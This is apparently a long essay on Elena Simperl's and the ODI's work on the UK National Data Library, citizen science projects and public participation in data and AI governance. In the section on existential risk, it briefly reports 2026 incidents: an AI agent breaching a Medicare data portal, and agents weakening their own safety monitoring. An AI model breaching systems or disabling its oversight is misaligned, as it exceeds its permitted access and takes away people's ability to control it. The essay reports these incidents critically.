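The UK government has set aside over £100 million for the library, according to its January progress report, *National Data Library* (2026), which lists the ODI among the organisations whose advice it considered. In June 2026 the government launched the library by renaming and redesigning data.gov.uk, which it promised to turn into a "single trusted gateway", according to Wray's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. The outside advisory group ended in September, and the Government Chief Data Officer now runs the library within the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

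So far the library is a better catalogue of open data. A minister told Parliament on 19 October that it had over 80 new collection pages on common topics and listed more than 46,000 other datasets (UK Parliament's *Research* (2026)). An MP had asked how long researchers waited for access, and the minister replied that most datasets need no approval.

Much of the work has been repair. In *The National Data Library*, Lanman and Panayotova (2026) report that the team tested 250,260 links in June and has since removed more than 60,000 broken ones and fixed others. This cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. Simperl has asked for this kind of unglamorous work, which benefits agents as much as people.

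The library is modular in that it links to data that other organisations hold. Personal data remains outside it. A separate pilot to connect health, education and childcare records in three local authorities began on the day of the launch. A Health Data Research Service with up to £600 million in funding was due to begin delivery by December 2026 and to be fully working in 2030.

The library's greatest weakness is that it cannot make anyone publish better data. *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) puts mandatory publication and mandatory standards out of scope. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, the journalist James O'Malley reports that Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told him the approach was "more carrot than stick", because departments would save money and run better services. O'Malley calls the lack of enforcement power perhaps the biggest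 missed opportunity of the launch. He points out that GDS could transform government websites in the 2010s because it could block other departments' digital spending.

O'Malley is probably right. The department that tidies a crime dataset bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to people outside it, and goodwill may not be enough when budgets are tight. The ODI can show publishers what to fix, but neither it nor the library can make them do it.

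The team is now rebuilding the site's search and plans to make APIs easier to find. The roadmap lists AI features under "later", among aims that are not commitments. The team is also redesigning the automatic tools that collect about 80% of the listings from other sites. The current tools limit how accurately the library can show when a dataset was created or last updated, and an agent needs those dates to avoid using crime figures from 2018.

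## Giving people a say over data and AI systems

Government departments decide which public data to release and in what form, and the people the data describes usually have no say. Simperl and her colleagues at King's and the ODI have studied ways to involve them, mostly under the heading of "participation", which covers three different arrangements.

At the first level of participation, people supply data, for example by photographing street lamps for researchers. At the second, an organisation consults people but decides alone. At the third, people share in the decision and can change or stop a use of data. Such scales go back to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation", which runs from empty gestures to citizen power. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) applies a similar scale to data, in which people inform, shape or govern its use.

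The Open Data Institute's *Policy intervention 5* also sorts participation by whether it happens in a dataset, in the organisation that looks after it, or in public policy. This doesn't determine how much power people have, since ministers can ignore even a citizens' panel on national policy.

### Citizen science in ACTION and IMPETUS

In citizen science, members of the public take part in research. Simperl coordinated ACTION, a three-year EU-funded project that began in 2019. According to CORDIS's *A bootcamp model to accelerate community science*, ACTION borrowed the six-month bootcamp from the start-up world and gave small citizen-science teams funding, training, mentors and digital tools. The teams studied light, soil, water, noise and air pollution. The EU's summary of results on CORDIS lists 17 pilots, which shared €200,000. Sixteen of them finished, involving about 1,200 volunteers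 in total.

Passani, Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *D6.4 Impact Assessment Report V2*, found that volunteers collected data in 14 of the 16 pilots, analysed or interpreted it in six, and helped develop the tools in five. Volunteers' control varied even within a pilot. High-school students in and around Oslo measured fine particles in the air with sensors that they could extend to record noise or carbon dioxide. In some schools the students chose the research question themselves, but in others the teacher set it, leaving students little say in what the data was for.

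Almost all the pilots reported that volunteers gained knowledge or skills, and 11 that volunteers felt more able to make a difference. General attitudes to science and the environment changed less, because many volunteers already cared about both when they joined. Passani and colleagues could not measure any effect on the environment, which they attribute to the projects' small scale and short duration. The evidence for the positive findings is also fairly weak, because the assessors were part of the ACTION consortium and surveyed participants in only seven of the pilots. For the rest, they relied on project managers and documents.

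Relying on volunteers for data was costly for ACTION, which spent about three euros on support for every euro's worth of volunteer work across the project. In the seven pilots with usable figures, volunteers gave 1,551 hours, worth about €29,000 at a postdoctoral researcher's wage. Only three pilots clearly saved money, and all three had experienced teams before they joined.

People who supply data can also reveal more than they intend. ACTION warned the team behind Street Spectra, which maps street lighting, that volunteers' uploads might give away their movements. *Talking Metadata* (Thuermer, Koesten and Simperl, 2023) examined how four citizen-science projects handle such traces, including locations and email addresses.

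IMPETUS, which succeeded ACTION in 2022, planned to give citizen scientists a little more control. Simperl led the work at King's, with Gefion Thuermer as scientific and technical lead. According to King's College London's *IMPETUS*, each of three funding calls would have one theme set by the organisers and another chosen by citizen scientists, who would also pick one of the prize winners. The plan offered a share in funding decisions, but only to people already active in citizen science.

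IMPETUS supported 129 projects and gave them more than €2 million, according to EUSEA's *The final IMPETUS accelerator draws to a close*. Ninety-seven of these projects were new (EUSEA's *The IMPETUS Project launches new citizen science toolkit*). The official summary on CORDIS says IMPETUS significantly increased the diversity and reach of citizen-science projects but gives no figures.

The first call's grants of €10,000 or €20,000 paid for six months' work, which may be too short to reach people who don't usually take part. citizenscience.eu's *Inclusion starts before the project* (2026) argues that short grant cycles leave too little time to build trust. ACTION's experience supports this. The pilots that reached people at risk of social exclusion during the pandemic, such as Water Sentinels and ReStart, already had communities that trusted them.

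### How a say gets lost

*When data meets citizens* (Thuermer, Walker and colleagues, 2024), which Simperl co-wrote, examined the role of citizens in two programmes that paid small firms to build products with data. Simperl had worked on one of them, Data Pitch. The study followed a Spanish company, HOP Ubiquitous, through an air-quality project in each programme.

In Data Pitch, the company used pollen forecasts from the Met Office, which are based on samples that volunteers collect on sticky tape. The company's intended customers were local authorities. An app for the public was outside the programme's scope, so nobody tested one with citizens. The volunteers supplied data and had no further part in the project.

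The other programme, SCIFI, began with consultation. Bruges polled its residents, learned that air quality was their main concern and chose it for a pilot. The company's plan included workshops for residents, but the project dropped them for lack of time and because it prioritised groups such as urban planners. In a shorter account, Thuermer attributes the lost engagement to technical problems, and the sensors did work poorly in Belgian temperatures. But the cities were also reluctant to show residents pollution data before they had a solution. An interviewee at the company said that when you empower citizens, "you do not want to offer them tools to fight you with".

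The study drew on 11 documents and four interviews, too few to show how common this is. Its explanation is plausible, though: the funders asked for benefits to citizens in general terms and didn't make anyone clearly responsible for them. Thuermer and colleagues propose that projects write a "data justice plan" alongside their usual data management plan, to keep attention on what citizens get in return for their data. They leave the plan's contents to later work, so the idea is still untested.

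The Open Data Institute (ODI) found a similar gap between hopes and practice across the UK. *Where is participatory data now*, which it wrote before the 2024 general election, describes participation as marginal and often experimental. Its examples range from people in Reading collecting data on air pollution, to citizens' juries giving their views on data sharing during the pandemic, to patients and other residents taking part in decisions about access to health data through the Liverpool Civic Data Cooperative.

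In separate research, the Open Data Institute groups the conditions for a participatory scheme's success into five categories: the participants, the other people involved, the resources available (money, time and technology), the scheme's design, and outside factors such as the political climate. SCIFI had trouble with at least two of these, resources and design, because it was short of time, had unreliable sensors and was designed mainly for planners. The ODI found that participatory schemes generally define success as a change in the lives of the people who take part. Most pilots are too short to show whether they meet this demanding standard.

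### The 2024 white paper

The ODI set out its policy in a 2024 white paper, *Building a better future with data and AI*. Artificial Lawyer's *ODI Targets GenAI's Lack of Data Transparency* lists five recommendations, which in short ask governments to:

1. widen access to good, well-governed public and private data;
2. enforce data protection and labour rights in the data supply chain;
3. give people more say in how others share and use data for AI;
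4. update intellectual property law to cover the training of AI models;
5. increase transparency about the training data of high-risk models.

The ODI's summary of the paper lists no authors, and Shadbolt commented on it in Research Live's *Reforms needed for UK to benefit from AI, says ODI*. Simperl leads the programme the paper belongs to, but the paper's positions are the institute's and not necessarily hers.

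The ODI argues that a choice between opting in and opting out is often not enough. People are tired of consent requests and rarely know what they are agreeing to, and neither answer lets them shape the system. The ODI wants individual control to cover prompts and feedback as well as training data. It also wants the public to help set the terms of use for critical national datasets, and asks the government to explore whether citizens' assemblies could take some decisions. It concedes that when governments invite participation, they usually stay near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. It also cites research suggesting that small communities have little chance of influencing a foundation model directly but better prospects in a specific field. For instance, a patients' group may be able to shape the rules for a hospital's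 data but not the training of a general chatbot.

The recommendation on labour rights concerns people who supply or prepare data for a living. The Open Data Institute cites a *Washington Post* estimate that more than two million people in the Philippines do such work, including labelling images and correcting text. A *Time* investigation in 2023 found workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour and had no health insurance or paid leave. Some workers see graphic material without warning or counselling, and a low rating can lock them out of a platform. Simperl's early microtask experiments used the same kind of labour and paid two cents an image.

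The ODI asks the UK to enforce the law in its own data-labelling market, press for better conditions abroad and fund organisations that set ethical standards. It also says data protection law can help workers directly. Gig workers already use it to obtain their job histories, pay records and rankings, and data workers could use the same kind of evidence to challenge a dismissal.

However, the UK has little direct power over an employer in Nairobi, and organisations that use a finished model often cannot tell who prepared its data. Government buyers could require developers to tell them, which would probably do more than voluntary standards. A boycott could hurt the workers it was meant to help. In May 2024, 97 data workers in Kenya told President Biden in a letter that the country needed these jobs, but not at any cost.

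### Data first, existential risk later

In the white paper's summary, the Open Data Institute also wrote that eighteen months into the AI boom, existential risks had "yet to materialise". These are risks that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks. The institute added that experts disagreed about whether AGI would ever arrive, and that the UK should return to the fundamentals of data.

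The case for acting on data problems in 2024 was good, because they were already harming people and governments knew of practical remedies. But the absence of a catastrophe is a poor reason to put existential risk second. People have to prepare for an existential disaster before it happens, and eighteen months without one is very little evidence about the danger.

The agent incidents of 2026 make this order of priorities harder to defend. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Both incidents were failures to control what an AI system did, though neither was close to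 an existential disaster. Better documentation of the systems' training data would not have prevented them. Data governance can help more narrowly, by limiting which records an agent can reach.

The Open Data Institute has continued to contrast headlines about AI capabilities, safety and risks with the importance of data. Simperl does not appear to have said publicly whether she agrees with the 2024 passage or whether the incidents have changed her mind.

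### Public benefit, young people and agents

*Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit* (Worth, Gurumoorthy and Simperl, 2025) mostly reports what speakers said at a King's symposium on the library in June 2025. The speakers thought local authorities, civil society and individuals were missing from the debate. They wanted the library to build trust through active engagement, such as London Data Week, and suggested exploring ways to pay individuals for their data.

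They also proposed measuring the library's success by how much data went in and out, and by how well it represented academia, industry, auditors and regulators. That list does not include the general public, so a library could do well on these measures while the people in its records had no say.

Simperl's more recent activities concern AI systems as well as data, though there is little public information about her part in them. According to King's College London's page *Professor Elena Simperl*, she has joined the Mind AI Commission and will help shape its recommendations on AI and mental health. The page also lists a feature on designing AI for young people's different lives, *There is no 'average' young person*, and an event planned for 3 February 2027 on who decides what an AI agent may do, but it doesn't give her role in either.

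The event's question is what it would take for people to find out what agents may do on their behalf, and to change it. That kind of control is at the top of the participation scale. A person who could stop an agent from sending emails or opening medical records would share in the decision, rather than only being consulted, as they would be in a survey about the agent.

### Slow, unrepresentative and easy to ignore

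Speakers at the symposium wanted a first version of the library soon, but participation takes time, so it is sensible to put more effort into it when the stakes are higher. A department can publish the locations of charging points without a citizens' jury, but a plan to link children's health and education records should have one. The ODI adds that if organisations ignore people's fears about data, mistrust may prevent those organisations from using it at all.

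Making participants representative is harder. SMIT (2025), a research group in Brussels, observes that participation often reaches the same well-connected citizens. This is consistent with ACTION, where many volunteers were already keen on the environment. Organisers can select people to mirror the population, as the People's Panel on AI did in 2023. This helps, but people with long working hours or little English may still decline unless organisers pay them and provide support. Lack of expertise is probably a smaller obstacle. Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022), in *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, report that citizens' juries coped with technical AI topics and produced detailed proposals.

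The most serious objection to consultation is that it can lend approval to decisions an organisation has already made. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, calls this "participation-washing". People inside AI companies worry about it too, according to research cited in *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects*. Organisers can reduce the risk by stating in advance what participants can change and explaining publicly why they reject any advice. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the consultation made any difference.

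There is some evidence that giving people a say can improve AI systems. The ODI reports that Anthropic used the opinions of about 1,000 Americans to write a set of principles for an AI model, and that the resulting model was slightly less biased than the standard one and just as capable. In pilots of WeBuildAI, a method for involving people in the design of algorithms, participants came to see decisions as fairer. Both results are encouraging, but the first comes from the developer, and the second concerns how fair the decisions seemed rather than how fair they were.

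People without any formal role have sometimes forced a change by objecting. The art site DeviantArt dropped its plan to use artists' work for AI training by default and now asks for their consent. Protests at Reddit were less successful. The company took over several communities that had shut down and signed deals with Google and OpenAI. Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, blocked users who deleted their contributions in protest at a similar deal.
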